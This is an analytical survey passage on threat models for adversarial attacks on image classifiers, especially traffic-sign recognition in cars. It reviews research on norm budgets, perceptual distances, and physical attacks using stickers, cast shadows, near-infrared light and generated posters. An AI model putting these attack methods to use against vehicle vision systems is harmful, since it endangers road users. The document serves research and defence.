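*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) distinguishes two ways a small distance can relate to visual similarity. A small distance is necessary for similarity if every picture that looks like the original is close to it, and sufficient if every close picture looks like the original. A norm budget needs both properties to describe an attacker whose changes must go unnoticed.

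A slightly rotated or shifted image can look like the original even when the pixel distance between them is large. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly until a network misclassified them. Each still looked like its original, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance at least 0.87. Both distances are about thirty times the customary budget for their norm.

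Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) found in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that training a model to resist L-infinity perturbations did not protect it against rotations and shifts. They tried a grid of 300 combinations of rotation and shift on each CIFAR-10 image and counted the image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all of them. An undefended model scored 25.94%. A model trained to resist L-infinity perturbations scored only 18.51%, although it labelled 84.92% of unaltered images correctly and 53.01% under a strong L-infinity attack. Both kinds of model scored below 1% on handwritten digits.

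The reverse gap was just as wide. Training on rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy under those changes to about 82%, but the model misclassified every image under the L-infinity attack. Rowe and colleagues then combined the two attacks by moving the picture and then adding a small perturbation, which reduced the L-infinity-trained model's accuracy to 3.52%. Their best training scheme, which alternated between L-infinity changes, spatial changes and combinations of both, reached 35.33%. The researchers report that viewers could not tell the perturbed pictures from ones that had only been moved, so a person who accepts a slightly turned picture has no reason to reject one that has also been perturbed.

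*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient. This matters for cars because a sign's size, position and angle change slightly from frame to frame as a car approaches it, so two consecutive frames of an untouched sign can lie far outside each other's ε-balls.

### Pictures that lie close but look different

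Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one for each norm, to test whether closeness is sufficient. Each participant labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. Some saw unaltered images, others saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and the rest saw images altered by about the same amount but meant to fool people too.

For the digits, a member of the team made these deceptive images by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, an algorithm kept the distance fixed and searched for changes that either preserved or damaged the picture's structure. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

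| Images and norm | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were confident in their answers, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.47 of the most confident group. On the CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell along with accuracy, so those participants mostly saw something ambiguous. In both cases, the size of the change alone didn't determine what people saw.

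These budgets are larger than those commonly used today. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the customary 0.5 for CIFAR images, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the customary eight. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published limit for what people overlook, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. The study also measured what participants called each image, not whether they noticed a change. Someone can see that a picture of a horse has odd colours and still call it a horse, so high accuracy wouldn't prove that the pictures look the same. The drop in accuracy does prove that pictures within a budget can look different.

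Some changes inside the ball also alter the correct label, which the ball was originally meant to keep fixed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the budget that make people read a different digit while the model keeps its old answer. A model that keeps its answer under every change up to ε will misclassify these images.

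Their automated method took a digit from the test set, found a similar-looking digit of another class, and moved the first towards the second within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. An automated attack limited in L0 succeeded 55% of the time, and its successful examples changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. For comparison, the closest ordinary 3 and 7 that Goodfellow found in the same dataset differ in 63 pixels.

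Tramèr and colleagues next tested a model that was proven to return the original label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever the change within the 0.4 budget. The model returned the original label on 96% of the automated examples. But people no longer agreed with all of those labels, and the model matched their answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits it matched them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was valid, but it showed only that the model's answer would stay the same, and the right answer can change within the budget.

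Because the test images are so tidy, a model can pass the usual tests for accuracy and resistance to noise by relying on clues that a person wouldn't use to read a digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the bright pixels. The count should reveal little about whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is a fairly good clue, and noise of 0.4 doesn't destroy it.

Norm-budget training made this problem worse. On the successful L-infinity examples at 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people 33% of the time, and a model adversarially trained at that budget never did. Agreement fell as the training budget grew, and even models trained for budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one. Random shifts and rotations during training helped somewhat, but models trained that way for large budgets still did worse than the undefended model. Defending against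 the whole ball does harm when the ball includes changes that turn one sign into another, though extra robustness to changes nobody can make is harmless.

Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 correspond to about 77 and 102 grey levels. Black-and-white digits are a special case, which Tramèr and colleagues used because no other image dataset had models that resisted such large changes. For photographs, they cite earlier work in which 16 levels were enough to make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and 32 were enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Both exceed the usual budget of eight levels. These experiments give no evidence that people would change their answer within eight levels, so a classifier that does has a defect.

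For photographs, the ball is then either too small or too large. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which produced an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model trained to ignore every change of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch. If their photograph had roughly the same dimensions as the road-sign crop, replacing the bird was half as large a change in L2 as making the crop slightly lighter.

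No distance formula will remove the conflict completely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if any two images with the same label are closer to each other than either is to an image with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because with an aligned distance one could store a single labelled example of each class and correctly classify every new image by giving it the label of the closest example.

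Alignment in this sense is a very strong requirement. A stop sign in snow at night would have to be closer to a stop sign at noon than to any speed-limit sign, even though the two stop signs look nothing alike in photographs. The proof therefore rules out a perfect guarantee that labels stay fixed. Predicting whether people can tell two pictures apart is a weaker requirement, and the proof does not rule out a distance that does this.

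### Distances that imitate human vision

One repair is to keep a fixed budget but replace the pixel norm with a better measure of similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures and gives identical pictures a score of 1. SSIM accounts for many of Wang and Bovik's examples. The lighter picture of Einstein scored 0.987 and the blurred one 0.641, though their squared errors were almost equal.

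But SSIM also errs in both directions. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 for the slightly turned horse. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 one of them scored against a noisy copy of itself. Swapping one actor's face for another's gave 0.95. Wang and Bovik's scores for the shifted Einstein images rise from about 0.40 with SSIM to 0.93 with CW-SSIM, a variant that tolerates small movements much better.

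Sharif and colleagues explain that combining several measures doesn't easily solve the problem either. Requiring an image to pass every test excludes images that look the same to people but fail one test, while accepting any image that passes at least one test includes all the images that look different but that some test fails to reject. A separate limit for each photograph might work better, but it would require a reliable way to set the limit, or asking people about each photograph.

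Learned perceptual distances take the repair further. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which feeds both pictures into a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. Its designers weighted these responses to match people's judgments about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues defined a threat model in which the attacker may submit any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They also trained classifiers against such attackers, hoping to cover many kinds of small visible change at once.

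Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, object that this only moves the problem to a second network, which decides what counts as similar without a written definition and whose workings are hard to inspect and probably unreliable. An attacker could fool both networks with an image that the second network wrongly places close to the original or far from it. They conclude that no certificate that relies on such a network can be sound. They also think that nobody can specify the general similarity of two images precisely enough for a proof, which is one of their reasons for continuing to certify norm balls, whose contents are at least exactly known.

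The objection is strongest against certificates. A proof that a model's answer is constant within some LPIPS distance could be mathematically valid, but where LPIPS doesn't match human perception, the proof wouldn't protect against changes that people overlook. An imperfect metric can still be useful for training and testing, because people can check a sample of the images within the chosen distance. Pixel norms have the same weakness, and it appears even without optimised images. Making a picture slightly lighter can move it further in L2 distance than replacing its subject.

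Mangal and colleagues accept that an Lp ball can't represent rotations and that imperceptibility was the original reason for small budgets, but they give other reasons to study norm robustness. Researchers can reuse methods developed for norm balls on other sets, for instance by limiting an angle of rotation instead of a pixel change. Models that are robust within the ball can also cope better with unfamiliar data, adapt better to new tasks and make predictions that are easier to interpret. These are good reasons to study norm balls, but they don't make pixel distance a better measure of what people see.

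### From visible to suspicious

Even a perfect measure of visibility would compare an altered picture with its original, which drivers don't have. They compare a sign with what they expect signs to look like, including dirt, dents, fading, stickers and snow. A conspicuous sticker may pass as ordinary vandalism, while a faint but regular pattern across the whole sign might look strange to someone standing next to it.

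Among the five action spaces, visibility corresponds to indistinguishable changes and suspicion to non-suspicious ones. Sharif and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing their study's limits. An airport guard looking for disguised travellers has to decide whether a face looks normal, and they say that measuring this would require a different experiment.

Attack researchers' claims about what makes people suspicious are mostly impressions. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) write that earlier attacks disguised as shadows, snow, stickers or weathering are often easy to spot because their patterns look unnatural. They may well be right, but they are also introducing a rival attack whose main advantage is being invisible to people. Someone who stands in front of a sign knowing it has been altered is also in a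 very different position from a driver passing it.

The human studies described so far don't settle the matter either, because their participants sat at a screen and named digits, animals and vehicles in thumbnail images. Whether drivers notice an altered sign depends on speed, distance, traffic and what else they are looking at, and those who notice it may not report it, depending on what they think it is and how much trouble reporting would be. A useful experiment would have people drive past altered and ordinarily damaged signs without knowing what the study was about, then ask them what they remembered. The reporting rate matters separately, because on a busy road a sign may come down within a day even if only one driver in a thousand reports it.

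How much an attacker needs to avoid suspicion depends on the plan. Looking ordinary matters if the altered sign has to stay up for weeks, but if the attack only has to work once, it doesn't matter if someone reports the sign the next morning. Even fewer attackers need to make the change invisible, because a change that passes for normal wear doesn't need hiding. Neither requirement translates naturally into a limit on pixel changes.

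### When the camera and the driver see different things

All these distances compare two camera images, which a person at the roadside never sees. Normally this makes little difference, because camera and eye receive roughly the same light, but an attacker can exploit cases where they don't.

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of what people can see. A filter can block it, but Zimmer and colleagues say modern cars often lack one. Filters cost money, and they make cameras worse at working in low light and detecting lane markings. The researchers tested infrared patterns on traffic signs in digital simulations and with real cameras. People can't see the patterns, but the camera records a colour shift, strongest in the red channel.

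In physical tests, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time under various lighting conditions, distances and angles, and it also worked from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It could make a classifier return a particular wrong sign, which earlier infrared attacks had not done reliably. These are the best results in each setting, so they are not typical success rates for passing traffic. They also depend on the camera having no infrared filter, the vehicle relying on vision alone, and the attacker being able to submit images to the target classifier and see its confidence in each answer. A detector that Zimmer and colleagues designed for this attack reached an F1 score of up to 99%, which means that at its best it missed few attacks and raised few false alarms.

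The infrared case is a stronger objection to the threat model than any of the noise or rotation examples. People see no change in the sign, while the change in the camera's picture can be as large as the light source allows. Learned perceptual distances fail here too. A driver shown the camera's two pictures would immediately see the difference, so a distance that imitated human vision perfectly would class this as a very visible attack. Such a distance predicts how a person would judge the camera's picture, but the person is looking at the sign itself.

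A sign can also show the driver one image and the camera another, because they view it from different angles. *DARTS*, a 2018 paper on deceptive traffic signs by Sitawarin and colleagues, describes signs whose image changes with the viewing angle, as on some novelty postcards. Both images can look like ordinary signs, so neither need arouse suspicion, and the pixel distance between them is as large as the distance between any two signs.

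Showing a false image to a camera but not to a driver in the same car is harder, because the two see the sign from nearly the same angle. If the camera sits half a metre from the driver's eyes, their lines of sight differ by only about 1.4 degrees when the sign is 20 metres away, and by just under 6 degrees at 5 metres. The sign would have to switch images within that angle, and at the right moment, since both lines of sight turn as the car approaches. Pedestrians and people in other lanes see the sign from much wider angles, so an attacker could hide the false image from them more easily than from the driver. If the car has no driver, these bystanders may be the only people in a position to notice.

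## What an attacker on the road can change

An attacker at the roadside alters one thing, such as a sign, and passing cars' cameras capture it in hundreds of different images. A threat model for this attacker must therefore specify both the changes the attacker can make to the scene and the conditions in which vehicles encounter it.

Let m stand for one change to the scene, such as a particular sticker in a particular place, and M for every change that the attacker has the access, materials and time to make. Let v stand for one view, meaning a combination of distance, angle and light, and V for all the views in which the vehicle meets the scene. C(m, v) is the picture that reaches the model once the light has passed through the lens, the sensor and the camera's software. The physical attacker's set is then

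P = { C(m, v) : m in M, v in V }

The attacker chooses m, but the road, the weather and the driver determine v.

An ε-ball needs a centre before it can be compared with P. The choice most favourable to the ball is the picture the same camera would have taken of the unaltered scene from the same view, since otherwise a car could leave the ball just by driving a metre forward. Even with this centre, neither set contains the other. Black tape on a white letter produces a picture that is in P but far outside an L-infinity ball of eight grey levels. The ball also includes pictures in which every value in the sky is shifted up or down by eight levels, in a pattern designed value by value, which nobody can produce by altering things at the roadside. The two sets do overlap, since a picture of slightly faded paint can be in both.

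Sensor noise could in principle produce any faint pattern by accident, but the chance of it matching even the direction of change in 1,000 chosen values is about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. P should therefore include only pictures that the attacker can produce with realistic probability.

If P lay inside the ball, a model that never erred in the ball would be safe from physical attack. If the ball lay inside P, a physical attacker could cause any error in the ball. Defenders of norm budgets rely on something like the second inference when they argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. They may be right about actual models, but they need experiments to show it, because the claim doesn't follow from the definitions of the two sets.

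### What the ball wrongly includes

Under an L-infinity budget, an attacker can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel crop separately, and can choose new changes for every frame. A car travelling at 20 miles an hour covers 250 feet in about eight and a half seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second records some 256 frames. The attacker could therefore set more than 38 million numbers during the approach. Someone who casts a triangular shadow on the sign sets only six, the coordinates of the shadow's three corners, and has to keep them the same for the whole approach.

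Much of the detail in the ball is also too fine to reach the model. Suppose that a stop sign 76 cm wide spans 120 pixels when the car is 40 feet away. At 250 feet it spans about 19, so each pixel averages a patch of the sign roughly 4 cm wide, and any finer pattern merges into a flat tone. Even at close range, cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022). Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and they get others slightly wrong. Researchers who design physical attacks therefore often penalise abrupt jumps between pixels and unprintable colours, both of which the ball permits.

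An attacker on the road can't alter the sky or most of the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that digital attacks usually alter the whole picture, including the background, while someone who tampers with a sign can't count on the background staying the same. As the car approaches, the sign may appear in front of a hedge, then a building, then open sky. An attacker could park a van behind it, but that is a coarse change and gives no control over individual pixels.

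Eykholt and colleagues also note that a change can be too faint for the camera to register. A physical attacker's changes must therefore exceed some minimum size, whereas a norm budget sets only a maximum. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the broader point that physical attacks typically need substantially larger changes than digital ones, because the changes must survive sensor limits, distortion and varying light. They are summarizing the field and did not measure this themselves.

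An attacker can keep a change discreet without making it faint. One attack confines a printed pattern to the edge of the sign, matches the colours and texture there, and leaves the number or arrow uncovered, because drivers look at those first. Its best reported success rate is 90%. The pattern is discreet because of its position and its resemblance to the sign, and an L-infinity limit measures neither.

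### One change for every view

A digital attacker can tailor a perturbation to one picture. A physical attacker has to settle on a single m before the car arrives, and it must work from far away and close up, in sun and under cloud. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) turned this requirement into a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage on average over many views:

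maximise over m in M the average of L(θ, C(m, v), y) over v in V

As before, L is the loss and y is the correct label. "Expectation" means an average, and the "transformations" are simulated changes of view. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* used the method to make solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

Averaging the loss across views filters out fragile patterns. A pattern that works only when its dots line up with the camera's pixels raises the loss in some views but not others, so its average effect is small. Large, high-contrast shapes tend to do better.

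The formula also makes the advantage of a fresh choice in every frame precise. Imagine a sign that a car photographs twice, once from afar and once from close by. Sticker A fools the model only from afar and sticker B only from close by. An attacker who must pick one causes an error in half the pictures, while an attacker who could swap them between frames would cause an error in both. In general, for any set of changes,

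max over m of [ average over v of L ] ≤ average over v of [ max over m of L ]

The left side describes the physical attacker. Norm-budget tests measure the right side, with a pixel change δ in place of m, because they search for a new worst case in every picture. So even if the norm ball contained exactly the right changes, these tests would overstate what an attacker who must commit to one change could do with them.

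Nobody has an exact formula for C, so researchers approximate it by rotating, rescaling and recolouring pictures. Wang and colleagues list the usual ranges, which include rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction, sizes from 0.25 to 1.25 times the original, and brightness shifts of up to 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest brightness shift is about 64 grey levels, eight times the usual budget for CIFAR images.

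An average success rate can hide the conditions under which an attack fails. A rate of 80% might mean that the attack works four times out of five at every distance, or that it always works beyond ten metres and never closer. A car that has to stop at a line would respond very differently in the two cases. The simulated views can also miss physical effects, so Eykholt and colleagues combined them with photographs of real signs taken from various distances and angles and in different light.

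### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues tested one fixed change from many positions. They put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to pass for graffiti or abstract art, and tried to make a classifier report a particular speed limit. They had built both target classifiers and had full knowledge of them. One, trained on American signs from the LISA dataset, labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained mostly on German signs from the GTSRB dataset, labelled 95.7% correctly.

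They photographed the sign from fifteen positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They counted an attack as successful only if the model read the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the driving tests, they mounted a smartphone camera on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame.

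| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA | 67% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB | 80% | 87.5% |

One successful photograph proves little, because the same stickers can fail from another position. The graffiti stickers failed at five positions, four of them 5 feet from the sign, and worked at every position 15 feet or farther away. The abstract stickers made the German-sign classifier confidently predict "Speed Limit 80" from 10 feet straight ahead, but it classified the sign correctly from the same distance at 15 degrees to the side.

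These results are now mostly of historical interest. The classifiers were small, and the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand, which a car's software has to do by itself. When they cropped more or less at random but kept most of the sign in the picture, the American-sign classifier returned the chosen speed limit only 70% of the time on average, though it still gave a wrong answer 90% of the time.

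The stickers still illustrate the shape of P well. They change a small part of the image by a large amount, stay fixed in place, and change nothing outside the sign.

### A shadow across the sign

An attacker doesn't have to touch the sign. Researchers have misled classifiers by shining laser beams and projecting patterns onto objects, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, did it by blocking light. They first examined 400 photographs of ordinary shadows and found that a surface in shadow keeps on average 43% of its lightness, while its colour barely changes. At that ratio, the grey level of a pure white patch falls from 255 to about 100, a drop of more than 150 levels over a large part of the sign. The shadow of a tree can cause the same drop.

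In digital tests, Zhong and colleagues drew one triangular shadow on each sign and searched for a position that would mislead the classifier, using only the model's confidence scores. Shadows of average darkness succeeded on 98.23% of the American signs and 90.47% of the German ones. Successful searches took an average of about 91 and 127 attempts, respectively. Paler shadows that left 70% of the lightness still worked on 73% and 67% of the signs, but even these would darken white paint by about 80 levels.

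They then used cardboard to cast a shadow on a real 25 mph sign and filmed it while moving towards it. The classifier misread all 220 frames and reported 35 mph in 95.91% of them. In a dark stairwell, with a torch in place of the sun, it misread between 95% and 100% of the frames for four signs. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) later applied simulated shadows to Street View pictures of real traffic signs.

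The attack needs one strong light source, and several lamps or an overcast sky would wash the shadow out. Zhong and colleagues excluded pictures in which the sign was already dark, and they outlined the sign by hand in every outdoor frame. They couldn't choose which wrong answer the classifier gave, probably because darkening part of a sign leaves so little freedom. The shadow of a fixed object also moves with the sun. In a simulation of the sun's path over eight German speed-limit signs, the misreadings lasted between dozens of seconds and several minutes. The time of day is therefore part of the view v, and an m that works at one moment may be harmless half an hour later.

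Shadows also fall on signs when nobody is attacking, so a classifier that misreads a sign because of a triangular shadow has a safety problem even without an attacker. But the attack searches for the worst shadow position, so its success rate overstates how often ordinary shadows cause such errors. Adding random shadows to the training images made both classifiers more robust, though most signs remained vulnerable. The share of signs that withstood the attack rose from under 2% to 41% for the American-sign classifier and from under 10% to 26% for the German-sign one, while accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 0.1 percentage points in both cases.

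### Patterns that cars read as signs

Sticker and shadow attacks alter an existing sign, but an attacker can also make recognition software detect a sign where there has never been one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to create new patterns, in the style of logos or street art, that the software classifies as a particular sign. An attacker could display such a pattern on a billboard or a T-shirt.

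No choice of centre makes an ε-ball useful here. If the centre is the empty roadside, the poster replaces a whole region of the image and falls far outside any usual budget. If the centre is a real stop sign, the poster is also far away, and most people no longer see a stop sign in it. If the centre is the poster itself, the model is already wrong at distance zero, so a guarantee that its answer stays the same within the ball only preserves the error.

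The researchers printed the patterns as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. They targeted detectors, which have to find a sign in the full picture as well as name it. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The pattern aimed at a 5 km/h limit succeeded in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The one aimed at a stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sun and 47.8% at night, so the same m can be strong in one part of V and mediocre in another.

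Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign in 97% of the runs. The researchers withheld the brands, and they acknowledge that two systems and two types of sign can't represent all cars. A false sign on the display also doesn't show that the car would brake in response.

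Direct control over individual pixels gave no advantage in Ma and colleagues' comparison. In simulated scenes, an older attack that adjusted its pattern pixel by pixel fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time, but its success against seven others ranged from 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign's stop-sign pattern averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors. Ma and colleagues attribute the older pattern's failures to overfitting, meaning that it exploited quirks of a single model. They say it is still poorly understood why their own patterns work so well on different detectors.

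The posters look less innocent than the idea suggests. The attacker wants people not to see a real sign, and in a user study of 121 participants, only 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained one, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought that the image was likely to appear in daily life, though that is more than the 12% for the older pixel-by-pixel attack.

A further experiment suggests why people and software classify some images differently. The researchers removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs. Without the word STOP, 19% of participants still recognised a stop sign, while the detector did so in 82% of the images. Without the usual shape, the figures were 35% and 62%, and without the colour, 28% and 69%. People seem to rely mainly on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour. An attacker can exploit that difference by drawing an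 object with a stop sign's shape and colour but without the word.

### What real attackers do

All three demonstrations come from researchers, so they show which attacks are possible but not whether anyone uses them. The best evidence on actual attackers comes from other fields. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) says that attackers generally use simple tactics to subvert machine-learning systems. The gradients in the title are the calculations that most optimised attacks use to find the most damaging change.

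Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no cases that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. In a 2023 presentation, they reported that the vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. When they examined some of the rest, they found evasion techniques that have been known for decades.

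Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by the number of times it queries the model, but in one phishing competition, time and expertise mattered as much. The winning team needed only 320 queries, compared with 608 for the team in third place, but the winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A review of leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning, of which only three gave any cost in money.

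Apruzzese and colleagues concede, however, that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. A successful adversarial example needn't reveal how someone made it. Criminals who send thousands of phishing pages a day also have a steady income to protect, while someone who tampers with a road sign may want to cause harm, make a point or show off. The economic argument still applies to roads, because a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it down or cover it.

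Sceptics conclude that demonstrations overstate the threat. Researchers choose the sign, the route and the weather, they often know the model or can query it freely, and failed designs are seldom published. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add that academic work often studies a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. For example, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that another group found that the stop-sign stickers didn't fool the best detectors of the time, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concluded that such signs posed no danger to detectors at that point.

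That conclusion is out of date, because Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector that needed no cropping, and the production cars in the DiffSign tests ran complete commercial systems. The general warning still holds, since ten passes on a sunny afternoon are weak evidence of how an attack would perform in traffic over a whole winter.

The sceptics' case is a reason to expect fewer attacks, but it doesn't justify the norm budget. If road attackers prefer crude methods, they will cover signs, remove them or use paint, and these changes lie even further outside the norm ball than a carefully placed sticker. A designer who takes this evidence seriously would rank the changes in M by the money, time, skill and risk of being caught that each involves. The ranking would leave out a faint pattern across every pixel, because an attacker on the road can't produce one with any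 amount of money.

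## Unrestricted adversarial examples

Any list of physical changes will miss some that its compilers didn't think of. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed dropping the list and letting the attacker use any image, as long as people agree on what it shows. The attack succeeds if the model labels the image wrongly. Both groups called such an image an unrestricted adversarial example.

Unrestricted adversarial examples don't have to start from an existing image or stay within a set distance of one. Without an original image whose label can be reused, people must label each new image.

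Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define both kinds of example in the same terms. Let O be the set of images that people can label, o(x) their label for image x, f(x) the model's label, and T a set of test images. The norm-budget examples are

{ x in O : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x), for some x′ in T }

and the unrestricted examples are

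{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Unrestricted adversarial examples include all norm-bounded ones, whatever the norm or budget. They also include every input that a model misclassifies without any attack, such as a clean photograph of a stop sign.

Song and colleagues considered an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one made to fool the model, instead of putting stickers on the old one. The new sign could be smaller and use another font, so long as people still read it as a stop sign.

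### Searching an image generator

Almost every possible image is meaningless static, so an attacker needs a way to search only among images that people can recognise. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their version takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, and produces an image g(z, y) of that class. It also includes an auxiliary classifier, c, which learns to classify images. The method produces a 3 that the target model classifies as an 8 in the following way.

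1. Train the generator on a large collection of digits.
2. Draw a random list z⁰, for which the generator produces an ordinary 3.
3. Adjust z step by step to reduce the sum

   −log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − t, 0) − λ₂ · log c(3 | g(z, 3))

4. Show the result to people, and count it only if they call it a 3.

Here f(8 | ·) is the target model's confidence in the label 8, c(3 | ·) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the label 3, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and t is a small tolerance. The first term falls as the target model's confidence rises. The second keeps z near its random start, so that repeated searches produce different 3s. The third falls as the auxiliary classifier's confidence rises. None of the terms limits the pixel distance from an existing image.

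Five online workers voted on each image, and the majority decided its label. Workers could also answer that an image wasn't legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary digits, the majority gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

| Target model | Images | Success of norm-limited attacks | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, weaker guarantee | Digits | at most 35.0% (ε = 0.1) | 86.6% |
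| Certified, stronger guarantee | Digits | at most 5.8% (ε = 0.1) | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained | Digits | 10.4% (ε = 0.3) | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained | House numbers | 59.9% (ε = 0.03) | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained | Faces, sorted by gender | 20.5% (ε = 0.03) | 91.1% |

The two columns of success rates measure different things. For the certified models, the test used only generated images that the model had already misclassified, and the percentage is the share that people accepted as the intended digit. It therefore measures how well the generator produces legible digits. When the intended digit was a 1, people accepted only about half of the images. Even so, the model with the stronger guarantee misread about 8,900 legible digits out of the 10,000 images that the search produced. The certificate remains valid, as Song and colleagues point out, because it covers only small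 changes to known images.

The generated digits looked more natural than heavily perturbed ones, but people could still usually pick them out. Song and colleagues raised the budget of an ordinary pixel attack until it fooled the two certified models about as often as their own method did. People saw an attacked image beside a real one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They identified the pixel-attacked image 92.9% of the time for one model and 87.6% for the other, and the generated image 76.8% and 78.2% of the time.

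The images were also much less effective against models they hadn't been designed for. Song and colleagues tested the digits that fooled the adversarially trained model on five other classifiers, which labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. When pixel noise was added to the generated digits, the lowest score fell to 63.0%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses would therefore lose most of the method's advantage.

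### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest in which attackers could make images however they liked. The announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), suggested photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and generated pictures. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people find very easy.

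Under the labelling rules, at least three people would look at each submitted image, and all had to be certain that it contained either a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. It also had to be real, not a toy, painting or other depiction, though a photorealistic rendering was acceptable.

A defending model could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It could abstain on every image an attacker submitted, but it had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers received the model and its source code. A single valid image that the model confidently mislabelled would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the rest would go to attackers.

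Letting a classifier abstain makes the goal more realistic, but a car still has to act when its classifier abstains. An attacker who wants the car to miss a stop sign may be satisfied with an abstention. Abstaining helps only if the car then slows down or checks the junction in some other way.

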